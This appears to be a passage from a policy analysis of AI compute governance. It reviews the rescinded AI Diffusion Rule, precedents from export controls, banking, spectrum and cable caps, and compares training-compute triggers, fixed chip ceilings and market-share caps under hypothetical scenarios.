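The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but exporters did not have to comply until May 15. On May 13 the administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, and that BIS would not enforce it in the meantime, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* notes that BIS still had to publish a formal notice of rescission and had given no date for a replacement.

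BIS issued three guidance documents the same day: a policy statement on chips used to train AI models, advice on preventing smuggling and a warning about China's advanced chips (Akin, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, 2025). In January 2026, BIS changed how it reviews licences for advanced chips with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

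A broader replacement did not get past the draft stage. On February 26, 2026, the Commerce Department sent other agencies a draft rule titled "AI Action Plan Implementation", according to Reuters' *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that the rule would have required American permission for virtually all exports of AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reported that it would also have required foreign companies to invest in the United States. An industry source told Axios that it was essentially "diffusion 2.0".

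The department withdrew the draft on March 13 without giving a reason. Freifeld (2026), in *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*, described this as the latest retreat in the administration's efforts to "revoke and replace" Biden's framework, ten months after it had announced the rescission. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) reports that on March 16 the department invited American companies to propose complete packages of AI technology for export. The administration was promoting sales abroad while continuing to review chip exports, and it had not replaced Biden's general system of country quotas and company percentages with another.

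### What an unenforced rule can show

The rule's text is good evidence of what each design requires of officials. To set the operator quotas, BIS had to forecast the size of AI clusters three years ahead, and it declined to give figures beyond 2027 because the industry was changing too fast. The percentage caps needed no forecast and had no end date, but they required BIS to approve each company and check its inventory. This is feasible for a few dozen large operators and would be much harder for every buyer of chips.

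The episode provides almost no evidence about how companies would have behaved under the rule. No country had to stop importing at 50,000 H100s, and no company had to build at home to be allowed to build more abroad. Some companies may have changed their plans between January and May, but nobody had tested the loopholes for small orders, lost chips or mergers.

A new administration rescinded the quotas and the percentages together, for reasons that had more to do with licensing and diplomacy than with how BIS defined the limits. The rescission is therefore not evidence against either kind of limit.

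The percentages were also a poor test of a cap like Jensen's, because a company that owned half the world's AI compute could have complied by keeping enough of it in the United States.

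## How fixed and percentage limits have aged in other fields

American regulators have used fixed and percentage limits in other industries for more than thirty years. They raised all the fixed limits described here, one of them nearly sevenfold in about fifteen months, but changed the percentages less. Two banking limits are still at their original 10%, although they restrict only mergers and acquisitions. A federal court twice rejected a 30% limit on cable companies because the regulator could not justify the figure.

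### Export thresholds for fast computers

The closest precedent for a compute threshold is the licence threshold for exporting high-performance computers. In the 1990s the US government measured these machines in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. From 1996 it required a licence to sell computers above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers in countries such as China, India and Russia, or above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers there. By October 2000 the threshold for these countries was 28,000. It then rose to 85,000, and in January 2002 the president announced an increase to 190,000, according to *Export Controls* (2002), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. For civilian buyers, that was a 27-fold increase in six years, or about 73% a year.

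Officials usually cited technological progress. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (March 2000) let companies export computers of up to 33,000 MTOPS to a lower-risk group of countries without an individual licence. Seven months later, a second rule from the bureau raised the limit to 45,000 MTOPS.

GAO repeatedly found the government's reasons weak. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) traced the 1996 decision to a Stanford University study that concluded governments could no longer control such computers. The study lacked evidence for this and did not assess what countries of concern could do with the machines. The government justified the 1999 increase by calling the computers "widely available" and "uncontrollable", but GAO could not assess the claim because no law or regulation defined those terms. In late December 2001, shortly before the president announced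 the rise to 190,000, the administration told Congress that high-performance computers would reach the market in large numbers early the next year, mainly machines with up to 32 Intel processors. IT World Canada reported GAO's conclusion that the increases "were not adequately justified".

GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that the government had never clearly stated which national security interests it was protecting at each level of performance. That helps explain why the threshold only went up. If officials had tied 7,000 MTOPS to a particular military use, they could have asked whether that use had become less dangerous. Instead, they mostly asked whether buyers could get similar machines elsewhere, which became easier to find every year. The 10^26 threshold in American state laws has the same weakness, because nobody derived it from a measured danger.

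The unit of measurement also went out of date. GAO found that when the threshold was 28,000 MTOPS, buyers could link machines that needed no license into clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS. Experts in government and industry agreed that MTOPS was no longer a valid basis for the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced it with "weighted teraflops", which adjust a computer's peak speed for its type of processor. The president told Congress that the new formula better separated special-order supercomputers from ordinary commercial systems, according to GAO's *Export Controls and High Performance Computers*. Ten years later, officials raised the limit on the new scale too (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*).

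A threshold on training compute avoids the clustering problem because it adds up the computation done by every chip in the run. Hardware limits are more vulnerable to changes in technology. The 2006 formula counts 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need but AI training hardly uses, so it is a poor measure of a modern AI chip's speed.

### The $50 billion line for banks

After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 applied stricter supervision to bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. Like training compute, size was a rough proxy that indicated how much damage a bank's failure might do, but not how likely the bank was to fail. Under *Sec. 5325* of the U.S. Code, a council of financial regulators could recommend a higher threshold for some of the stricter standards.

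In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion. US GDP had grown by about 37% since 2010, before adjusting for inflation, so a threshold tied to it would have reached only about $69 billion. Most of the increase therefore came from a decision to supervise fewer banks strictly rather than to adjust for economic growth.

In 2019, regulators created four categories for large banks, starting at $100 billion in assets, according to the Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Study of the Effects of Size and Complexity of Financial Institutions* (2025). Requirements then depended on risk indicators, such as short-term funding and cross-border activity, as well as size. AI laws that combine a compute threshold with capability tests would work similarly.

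In the spring of 2023, Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic failed. Each had between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets, above the original threshold and below the new one, though regulators still applied some standards to banks of that size. The Council concluded that the Dodd-Frank Act had limited the spread of the shock but that some rules might need recalibrating. In its review of Silicon Valley Bank, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that looser standards and supervision after 2018 had contributed to the failure.

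These failures show the risk of raising a threshold mainly to reduce the burden on companies, although the banks might have failed even if the $50 billion threshold had stayed in place. Companies benefit immediately, but the harm may appear only years later, when a company below the new threshold gets into trouble.

The American Bankers Association's *Spring 2026 Legislative Priorities* (2026) asks Congress to adjust asset thresholds once and then index them, for example to nominal GDP. Congress would then not have to choose a new number every few years. Indexing to GDP works reasonably well for banks because the government already publishes GDP, and both GDP and bank assets are measured in dollars.

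### A spectrum cap that became a share

Mobile phone companies need radio spectrum, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses in the United States. In 1994 the FCC barred any company from holding more than 45 megahertz (MHz) of the 180 MHz then available for mobile service in an area. It raised the cap to 55 MHz in rural areas in 1999 and everywhere in 2001, then abolished it at the start of 2003.

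The FCC has since reviewed deals case by case. It looks more closely at any deal that would give a company more than about a third of the spectrum suitable for mobile service in an area. In 2004 that was roughly 70 MHz. As the FCC made more spectrum available, the threshold in megahertz rose while the fraction stayed the same.

The change was less abrupt than it sounds, because the old caps also amounted to shares of a known total. Of 180 MHz, 45 MHz was 25% and 55 MHz was 31%. The bigger change was that the limit became a trigger for review rather than a ceiling. A company above one-third can still get its deal approved, perhaps after selling some licences, whereas a company above the old cap needed a waiver.

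The FCC knows who holds spectrum licences because it issues them, an advantage no compute regulator has. Even so, companies have argued over which frequencies to count. Low frequencies travel farther and pass through walls more easily, so a megahertz of low-band spectrum can be worth more than a megahertz at higher frequencies. In 2014 the FCC began giving extra scrutiny to large holdings below 1 gigahertz. A compute regulator would face a similar problem with H100-equivalents, which count two chips as equal even if one has much more memory.

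### The 10% limits in banking

#### Deposits

In 1994 Congress allowed banks to merge across state lines but barred acquisitions that would give one company more than 10% of the nation's deposits. The limit never applied to a bank that grew by attracting customers (Fortune, 2023). No bank was near 10% at first, and regulators did not calculate the shares under the law's definition until 2003.

The Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Study & Recommendations Regarding Concentration Limits on Large Financial Companies* (2011) gives the shares of the three largest banks at the end of each year:

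| Share of US deposits | 2003 | 2004 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | 7.41% | 9.99% | 10.01% | 10.61% | 11.99% |
| JPMorgan Chase | 3.76% | 6.83% | 7.43% | 9.99% | 8.49% |
| Wells Fargo | 4.55% | 4.61% | 4.15% | 9.90% | 9.94% |

The large jumps came from acquisitions. Two of the banks ended a year at 9.99%, which suggests they were managing their deposits to stay under the limit, though year-end figures alone can't prove it. Bank of America went over 10% by buying institutions the limit did not cover. In 2010 Congress extended the limit to acquisitions of all insured deposit-taking institutions.

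The Council also described how a bank could get around the limit by replacing some of its deposits with less stable funding and then buying another bank. The replacement would lower its share of deposits without reducing its total assets. A cap on AI compute that exempted gaming cards would encourage a similar switch from capped chips to gaming cards.

In 2011 the Council expected the limit to keep banks from growing far beyond 10%, because large banks had rarely gained much market share without acquisitions. JPMorgan held 11.2% of US deposits in early 2023, according to Risk.net's *JP Morgan heading for highest ever share of US deposits*. This measure may differ slightly from the legal one, but the bank must have passed 10% mainly through internal growth, since the law barred it from doing so through acquisitions. JPMorgan Chase's *2025 Annual Report* puts its retail deposit share at 11.1%,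 two percentage points higher than in 2019.

JPMorgan then bought First Republic under an exception for failing banks. Critics argued that such rescues make the largest banks larger. PYMNTS describes a bill in Congress that would let regulators override the limits only if they found this essential to financial stability. The Congressional Record shows that the House considered a version, the *Failing Bank Acquisition Fairness Act*, in 2026. A compute cap might need a similar exception, because if a large AI company failed, the companies best able to take over its data centres might already be at the cap.

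#### Liabilities

The Dodd-Frank Act added a second limit in 2010. It bars an acquisition that would leave a financial company with more than 10% of the liabilities of all financial companies but, like the first limit, doesn't restrict internal growth. Liabilities include more than deposits, so a bank can't avoid this limit just by changing how it funds itself.

The limit was hard to apply as Congress wrote it. The law required most companies to calculate their liabilities by weighting their assets for risk and then subtracting their capital. Hundreds of companies had never done this calculation, and for bank holding companies it gave a total 37% lower than ordinary accounting. The law also required the total from the end of the previous year, so a company planning a merger in January would need a figure that regulators might not have for months.

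The Council recommended three changes to the calculation:

- Companies without risk-weighted figures would use ordinary accounting until they had them.
- The total would be an average of the two most recent year-end figures, so that one large company's entry or exit would not move it too much.
- The Federal Reserve would publish the total by July 1 each year, and that figure would have legal force until the next one.

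The Federal Reserve now publishes total financial sector liabilities each year, in notices such as its *Announcement of Financial Sector Liabilities* (2024). The total was $21.63 trillion in 2015, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed Calculates Liability Concentration Limit* (2015), and is $23.85 trillion for the year to June 2027, according to the procurement site Govly. It has grown by only about 10% in eleven years, so a year-old figure is still accurate enough.

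### The cable cap and what the courts required

In 1992 Congress told the FCC to set a limit on how many cable customers one company could serve, so that a large company could not block new television channels from reaching viewers. The FCC chose 30% in 1993. It suspended enforcement while companies challenged the law, and revised its calculation twice but kept the limit at 30%.

The FCC estimated how many subscribers a new channel needed to survive. It divided that number by the total number of subscribers, and then by the fraction of homes the channel would reach on systems that agreed to carry it. The result was the share of the market that had to remain open to the channel.

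| | 1999 calculation | 2008 calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers a channel needed | 15 million | 19.03 million |
| Total subscribers | about 80 million | about 96 million |
| Fraction reached on a willing system | 50% | 27.42% |
| Share of the market that had to stay open | 40% | 70% |
| Large companies assumed to refuse the channel | two | one |
| Limit for each company | 30% | 30% |

In *Time Warner Entertainment Co., L.P. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2001), the D.C. Circuit rejected the FCC's first calculation. If one company refused a channel, a 60% limit would still leave 40% of the market open. The FCC had reached its 30% limit by assuming that two companies might refuse together, but it had no evidence that cable companies colluded or were likely to. The law did not allow the FCC to restrict companies merely because two of them might independently refuse the same channel.

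In its second calculation, the FCC set the limit so that a channel could survive refusal by a single company, as the court had suggested, but new estimates again produced 30%. The D.C. Circuit struck down the limit in *Comcast Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2009). The estimate of how many subscribers a channel needed came from data for 1984 to 2001, and the FCC had largely ignored satellite television, which had grown to about a third of the market. A cable company that refused a popular channel could lose customers to satellite, so its market share alone did not show how much power it had. The FCC replied that satellite competition was difficult to measure, but the court did not accept this as a reason to leave it out.

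Comcast, the largest cable company, had 25% of subscribers when the court ruled, according to *Court rejects cap on cable market share* (Yao, 2009). The cap still affected Comcast, which told the court that it had not pursued an acquisition because of it.

In 2001 the court reviewed another FCC rule, which limited a cable company's own programming to 40% of its channels. It accepted that no agency could show why 40% was better than 39% or 41%, but it required a rational connection between the evidence and the number. It found none, and wrote that the FCC seemed to have "plucked the 40% limit out of thin air".

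A regulator that adopted Jensen's 5% figure as a ceiling would have trouble meeting this standard. Suppose it used the FCC's method and found that an AI lab needed 2% of the world's compute to compete, and could rent a tenth of the compute held by willing owners. Willing owners would then have to hold 20% of the world's compute. If one owner refused to deal with the lab, that would justify a cap of 80%. Even if the five largest owners refused together, the cap would be 16%. To justify a 5% cap if only one owner refused, the regulator would have to show that a lab needed 9.5% of the world's compute.

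Jensen is concerned with economic and strategic power more generally, so a regulator could use another method. It would still have to explain why that power becomes dangerous at around 5% and why competition does not keep it in check. A court would be less demanding if Congress put the percentage in the law itself, as it did with both banking limits, because the "arbitrary and capricious" test that the cable cap failed applies to agencies, not Congress.

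Cable companies also had a free-speech argument, because they choose which programmes to show. The court relied on that argument in 2001, but in 2009 it decided the case under the ordinary test for agency rules. Judges could therefore strike down a poorly explained compute cap even if they did not treat running an AI model as speech.

The FCC had weaker data than the bank regulators. It allowed subscriber numbers from "any generally accepted" commercial report, and Consumer Reports (2013) asked it in a filing to make companies report the figures instead. A company close to the 30% cap would have had good reason to dispute a commercial estimate, though the court struck down the cap for other reasons.

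### Position limits in commodity markets

Jensen compared a compute ceiling to position limits, which cap how many futures contracts one trader can hold, to stop that trader from cornering a commodity. A futures contract is an agreement to trade something at a set price on a later date. If one trader holds enough contracts to buy as the delivery date approaches, sellers may be unable to find enough of the commodity elsewhere and have to pay that trader's price to get out of their contracts.

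The Commodity Futures Trading Commission limits a trader's position in the delivery month to no more than 25% of the "deliverable supply". This is the amount of the commodity that meets the contract's terms and that sellers could reasonably get to the agreed delivery points. The exchanges estimate this supply, and the Commission checks their estimates. The Commission then publishes the limit as a number of contracts, so traders can check their positions without estimating the supply themselves. Under its 2020 rule, a trader may hold up to 1,200 corn contracts, or 6 million bushels.

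A compute regulator could likewise publish its cap as a number of H100-equivalents. The two markets are otherwise very different. Deliverable supply covers one product at a few named places, and companies that use futures to protect a real business against price changes can get exemptions. A trader over the limit can sell contracts within minutes, while a company with too many AI chips would have to sell data centres or find tenants for them.

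In 2012 a federal judge threw out an earlier set of the Commission's position limits because the Commission had not properly decided whether the law required it to find limits necessary before setting them. The Commission included such a finding in the 2020 rule.

### Where the comparison with compute breaks down

The banking limits work mostly because Congress restricted acquisitions, which had been the main way banks grew. AI companies add compute mainly by buying or renting chips. A law that copied the banking limits would have let Google reach a quarter of the world's compute, because Google got there largely by designing its own chips and ordering them in large numbers. A compute cap would have to restrict ordinary purchases to have much effect, and none of the banking limits has done that.

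Restricting only acquisitions also gives regulators more time. A bank asks for permission before a merger, so officials can calculate its share once, using the companies' figures. If a cap applied to ordinary growth, a company could exceed it whenever a delivery of chips arrived.

The banking total is also much easier to keep current than a total for compute. A regulator could average the last two year-end figures for the world's compute and publish the result each July, as the Council recommended for liabilities. If the total grew 2.6-fold a year, the published figure would be less than half the true total when it took effect and about a sixth of it a year later. A company that held exactly 10% of the true total throughout would appear to hold 23% at first and 61% after a year. If the regulator instead published quarterly figures three months late, without averaging, the company would appear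 to hold 13% at first and 16% just before the next update.

Banks must report their figures to regulators, and the FCC has its own licensing records. No government collects equivalent figures for AI compute. The United States could require them from American companies and from foreign companies with American data centres, but it could not easily require a Chinese company to report chips in China. A cap based on American compute would avoid part of this problem and be closer to the banking limits, which use national totals.

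A limit based on a national total can also favor foreign companies, as the Council noticed in the liabilities limit. American companies count their liabilities worldwide, while foreign companies count only those of their American operations. A large foreign bank could therefore buy an American bank when the American bank could not buy the foreign one. Suppose a compute cap allowed each company 1 million chips and used the same rule. An American company with 900,000 chips, all in the United States, could not buy a foreign company with 900,000 chips, 50,000 of them in the United States. The foreign company could buy the American one, because the combined company would count only 950,000 chips.

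## The two designs tested against the same events

Past limits on banks, computers and cable companies changed for many reasons at once, so they can't show how a compute limit would respond to any single development. An invented industry can. Suppose the world has 20 million chips, measured in H100-equivalents. Company A owns 3.52 million of them (17.6%), about as many as Microsoft owned at the end of 2025. Companies B and C own 3 million each (15%), and nobody else owns more than 1.6 million (8%). Now compare three possible laws:

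- A training trigger: a developer must report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations.
- A fixed ceiling: no company may own more than 4 million chips.
- A share cap: no company may own more than 20% of the world's chips.

The ceiling and the cap start at the same level, because 4 million is 20% of 20 million. They differ later only because the ceiling is fixed and the cap is relative. Each event in the table starts from the position described above, except the last, in which officials start with an estimate of only 16 million chips.

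| Event | Training trigger | Fixed ceiling | Share cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every company doubles its chips | No effect | A, B and C are over, with 7.04, 6 and 6 million | No effect, as A still has 17.6% |
| A new algorithm cuts the training compute needed by two-thirds | A model that took 2.4 × 10^26 operations now takes 8 × 10^25 and is exempt | No effect | No effect |
| A triples while the others stand still | No effect | A is over, with 10.56 million | A is over, with 39% |
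| B and C merge | No effect | The new company is over, with 6 million | The new company is over, with 30% |
| Officials raise their estimate of the world total by a quarter | No effect | No effect | A drops from 22% to 17.6% and is no longer over |

### Every company doubles

At the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, the world's stock of chips doubles in under nine months. If every company grows at that rate, their shares stay the same, so a law against concentrated power need not restrict them. The share cap rightly allows this growth. The fixed ceiling would hold A, B and C at 4 million chips each, and if the smaller companies still doubled, A's share would fall to 12%. Some legislators might welcome that, but it would be an unintended effect of the ceiling. With the 49 million chips projected for December 2026, a ceiling of 4 million would be equivalent to an 8% share cap.

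The training trigger also correctly imposes nothing yet, because having more chips does not make any existing model more dangerous. It applies once a developer uses the chips for a larger training run. The ceiling is a poor way to find such runs, because 29,000 chips can perform 10^26 operations in 100 days, and that is less than 1% of the number of chips it allows.

### A better algorithm

Suppose a model that can help someone build a weapon takes 2.4 × 10^26 operations to train, and a new method cuts this by two-thirds. That is one year of ordinary progress at the threefold rate assumed earlier. To keep covering the model, officials would have to lower the trigger to just under 8 × 10^25 operations. A company with 10,000 chips, or 0.05% of the world's compute, would have needed 23 months to train the model and now needs less than eight. The company is far below both hardware limits, so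 unless the trigger is lowered, none of the three laws covers the model.

*The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on MIRI's draft agreement, addresses this by having states restrict research that would make the compute threshold less effective, as well as ban training above it. People could still run existing models. The paper argues that avoiding training dangerous models is much easier than containing them afterwards, because containment would mean monitoring even small clusters that could run them. The answer is coherent, but the research restriction is a heavy burden and hard to verify, since inspectors can't track ideas the way they can count chips.

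Whether the algorithm concentrates power depends on who has it. If its inventors publish it, everyone benefits. If A keeps it secret, A's 3.52 million chips can do the training work of 10.56 million, which gives it 39% of the world's effective training capacity, but its share under the cap is still 17.6%. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* acknowledges a similar gap in its proposal to stop states from scaling up their inputs faster than their competitors, since a state with more efficient algorithms could still deploy its models more widely and gain economic and military advantages.

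### The leader triples

If A triples its chips while no one else adds any, it has 10.56 million out of 27.04 million. Both hardware limits prevent this, the ceiling by stopping A at 4 million and the share cap by stopping it at 4.12 million, a quarter of what the others own. The trigger doesn't limit how many chips A can own. It still works for finding risky models, because A must report each model above 10^26 operations, but it is useless against concentrated power.

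Competitors usually add compute too, so shares change more slowly. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute, and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world total triples. They reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Even a 20% cap would allow the two companies to reach 40% together, because it applies to each separately.

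### Two companies merge or pool their chips

If B and C merge, both hardware limits block the deal. The trigger applies only if the merger leads to a larger model. If each company had been training models with 6 × 10^25 operations, a joint run could use 1.2 × 10^26, and the new company would have to report it. Requiring a report is reasonable for a law about risky models, but it would not stop the merger.

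Pooling is harder to deal with because B and C could remain separate companies and sign a contract to train one model on all their chips. Each would still own 15%, so a share cap would work only if it counted chips under joint control. Competitors already share compute in a looser way. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX, which has its own AI lab, rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. The OECD warns that arrangements between firms at the same level of the supply chain can lead to information sharing or collusion. It thinks the risk may be fairly low at the leading edge of AI infrastructure, though, because technology changes quickly there.

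Epoch AI tracks chip use at five AI labs. At the end of 2025, the only two that would have come close to a 20% limit by merging were OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Together they used about 3.3 million H100-equivalents, which was 21% of the chips running or 17% of those sold.

The result changes if the law treats a country as one actor. According to *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the EU 5%. A national project that took over all American compute would far exceed a 20% cap, even if none of the companies it absorbed had.

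*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a US-led partnership between allied governments and companies that would have priority for advanced chips and frontier training runs. According to the paper, such a project would probably have better security and safety standards than private companies, but would also reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one. Preventing dangerous models therefore conflicts here with limiting the concentration of power. A strict share cap might forbid the project even if it made dangerous models less likely, while a FLOP threshold would allow it however much power it concentrated.

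### A new estimate of the world total

In the last event, officials first count only the 16 million chips that are running, then decide to count all 20 million sold. Nothing has changed in any data centre, so neither aim justifies changing a company's duties. The trigger and the ceiling leave those duties unchanged because they do not use the world total. Under the share cap, A's limit is at first 3.2 million chips, so it has to sell 320,000 chips, worth nearly $10 billion at MIRI's 2025 price of about $31,000 each. Under the later count, A would not have had to sell any.

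A change of a quarter is larger than the likely error in the number of chips sold, but smaller revisions can matter too. Epoch AI raised its estimate of the computing power of Google's TPU chips by 36% in January, according to the *Changelog* (2026) for its sales data. If a company owned 20 of the world's 100 units of computing power, all in TPUs, that revision would give it 27.2 out of 107.2, or about 25%.

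Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for its ownership data describes another mistake. Until April 2026, the data counted some of Oracle's Nvidia chips a second time in the "Other" category, which inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. Epoch AI had earlier put the five largest owners' share at about two-thirds and now puts it at 71%. The correction probably explains most of the difference, because the five owners' 14.2 million H100-equivalents are 68% of 21 million but 71% of 20 million.

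These errors in the total don't affect a fixed ceiling, but it still depends on an accurate count of each company's chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* raises Meta's assumed share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue from about 11% to 13% for 2025, partly because Meta's capital spending had grown quickly. This change adds nearly a fifth to Meta's estimated purchases.

### What each rule permits at the extreme

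A market-share cap allows any level of danger if companies grow at the same rate. Suppose five companies own 4 million chips each. At 40% utilisation, each can perform about 1.4 × 10^28 operations in 100 days. If they all grow tenfold, each can train a model with 1.4 × 10^29 operations and still has 20% of the chips. The cap never restricts them, however capable their models become. It also doesn't measure the companies' power over people who own no chips, which may grow as the total number of chips grows.

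A training trigger allows any level of concentration. One company could own all 20 million chips and train a model using just under 10^26 operations every three and a half hours without reporting any of them. If it trained larger models, it would have to report them but could keep all the chips.

The fixed ceiling limits how many chips one company can use, but a ceiling of 4 million still allows a run of 1.4 × 10^28 operations. Its effect on concentration depends on the size of the industry. At the end of 2023, when chip designers had sold about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, one company could have owned all of them without exceeding the ceiling.

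Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China, tries to control both problems. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, all AI companies would work under the same compute ceiling and would have to publish the research behind their models, so none could keep an algorithm like A's to itself. The AI Futures Project predicts that under the plan, about ten AI companies in three to six countries would have at least a quarter of the leader's compute by 2035.

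That would still allow one company to dominate. If nine other companies each had a quarter of the leader's compute, the leader would have 31% of the group's total. Astral Codex Ten defends the plan but raises the concern that a government might adopt the parts that concentrate power, such as the ban on new open-weight models, without the duty to publish research.

### Combining fixed and relative limits

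A legislature could also combine the two designs in less ambitious ways. The table shows how four such combinations respond to the same events. None responds to the new algorithm, because they all count chips, so each would need a separate training trigger to help find risky models.

| Design | Every company doubles | A triples | B and C merge | World total revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% cap above a minimum stock | Allowed | A stops at 4.12 million | Blocked | A may buy chips again |
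| Fixed number, reset each year | A, B and C stop at 4 million until the next reset | A stops at 4 million | Blocked | No effect until the next reset |
| 5% trigger for supervision | Allowed | Allowed, with supervision | Allowed, with supervision | A remains under supervision |
| 20% limit on acquisitions | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | Matters only if A has a deal pending |

#### A share cap above a minimum stock

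A minimum stock keeps small owners out of scope. A clause might say:

> A company that owns more than 1 million H100-equivalents may not acquire more if this would give it over 20% of the world total.

The regulator would need an estimate of the world total, plus full inventories from companies above the minimum. At the end of 2025, only the five largest owners were above the minimum.

The minimum of 1 million chips would not exempt any company that the 20% cap would otherwise restrict, because 20% of the world total of 20 million chips is 4 million. A minimum makes a difference only when the world total is below the minimum divided by the cap, which here is 5 million chips. With a 5% cap, the minimum would matter up to a world total of 20 million.

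A minimum is more useful when the cap applies to a regional total. If the EU has 5% of the world's compute, or about 1 million H100-equivalents, a 20% cap would be only 200,000. A European legislature might reasonably exempt a company of that size, but a minimum of 1 million would exempt everyone, so the legislature would have to choose a lower one.

The main weakness is that the minimum, like any fixed number, goes out of date. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre has about 700,000 H100-equivalents and finds that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a single site could soon exceed the minimum. A lower minimum would not help identify risky models either, because the clause would still apply only to companies above 20%.

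#### A fixed number reset each year

A regulator could turn the percentage into a number of chips and keep it for a year:

> Each January, the regulator shall publish the world total. Until the next publication, no company may acquire H100-equivalents that would take its holdings above 20% of that figure.

A company-level limit needs one official estimate a year, after which each company can check its own inventory. *Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, objected to the planned country quotas because a seller could not know whether a sale would push a country over its limit unless a government office reviewed and added up all sales. A company-level limit mostly avoids that problem because a company knows how many chips it owns.

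The market-share cap's main weakness is that the total number of chips grows during the year while the limit stays fixed. If the regulator had published a total of 20 million in January 2026, the limit would have been 4 million chips. On the growth path projected earlier, that would have been 16% of the actual total by March, 13% by June, 10% by September and 8% by December. The limit would then have jumped to 9.8 million in January 2027, giving companies a reason to delay orders until the new year. Quarterly publication would keep the effective cap between about 16% and 20%, but only if officials could produce each figure almost immediately.

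The clause restricts new purchases but does not force sales, which also makes errors less harmful. If officials had published 16 million by mistake, A could not have bought more chips that year, but it would not have had to sell 320,000.

#### A share trigger for supervision

A legislature could use a low percentage to decide which companies officials should watch, as Jensen suggested with his 5% example:

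> A company that owns or uses more than 5% of the world total on two quarterly counting dates in a row must report its chips, its compute contracts and every model it trains with more than 10^24 operations.

This design can work with rougher data than a ceiling can, because a mistake would give a company some extra paperwork rather than take away its data centres. Epoch AI's 90% ranges for the five labs show that officials would rarely be in doubt. As shares of 16 million running chips at the end of 2025, the ranges for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were entirely above 5%, and SpaceXAI's was below it. Only the range for Meta's lab, 4% to 10%, included 5%, and Meta would be covered as an owner anyway.

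The clause would also give officials information that a training trigger would not. Anthropic, for example, would have to report any 2026 Claude models that took between 10^24 and 10^26 operations to train. But a lab with 30,000 chips, or 0.15% of the total, could train a 10^26 model without coming under supervision, so the training trigger would still be necessary.

The main weakness of supervision is that it does not stop anyone from growing. If A tripled its chips, officials would have an accurate record of its 39% share, but they would need another law to do anything about it.

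#### A limit on acquisitions only

A clause modelled on the American banking limits would leave ordinary growth alone:

> No company may buy another company or a data centre, or rent chips for more than a year, if this would give it control of over 20% of the world total. Purchases of new chips are exempt.

Officials would need a recent world total and the inventories of the companies involved only when someone proposed a deal. Including long rentals would cover some of the ways B and C could pool their chips without merging. B and C might still avoid the rental clause by signing a series of eleven-month contracts, so the clause would have to count renewals.

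The clause's main weakness is that it exempts new chips, and AI companies grow mostly by adding new chips. It could also protect a leader that grew this way. Suppose A triples its chips, which the clause allows, and B and C then try to merge to compete with A. Together they would have 6 million of 27.04 million chips, or 22%, so the clause would block their merger while leaving A with 39%.
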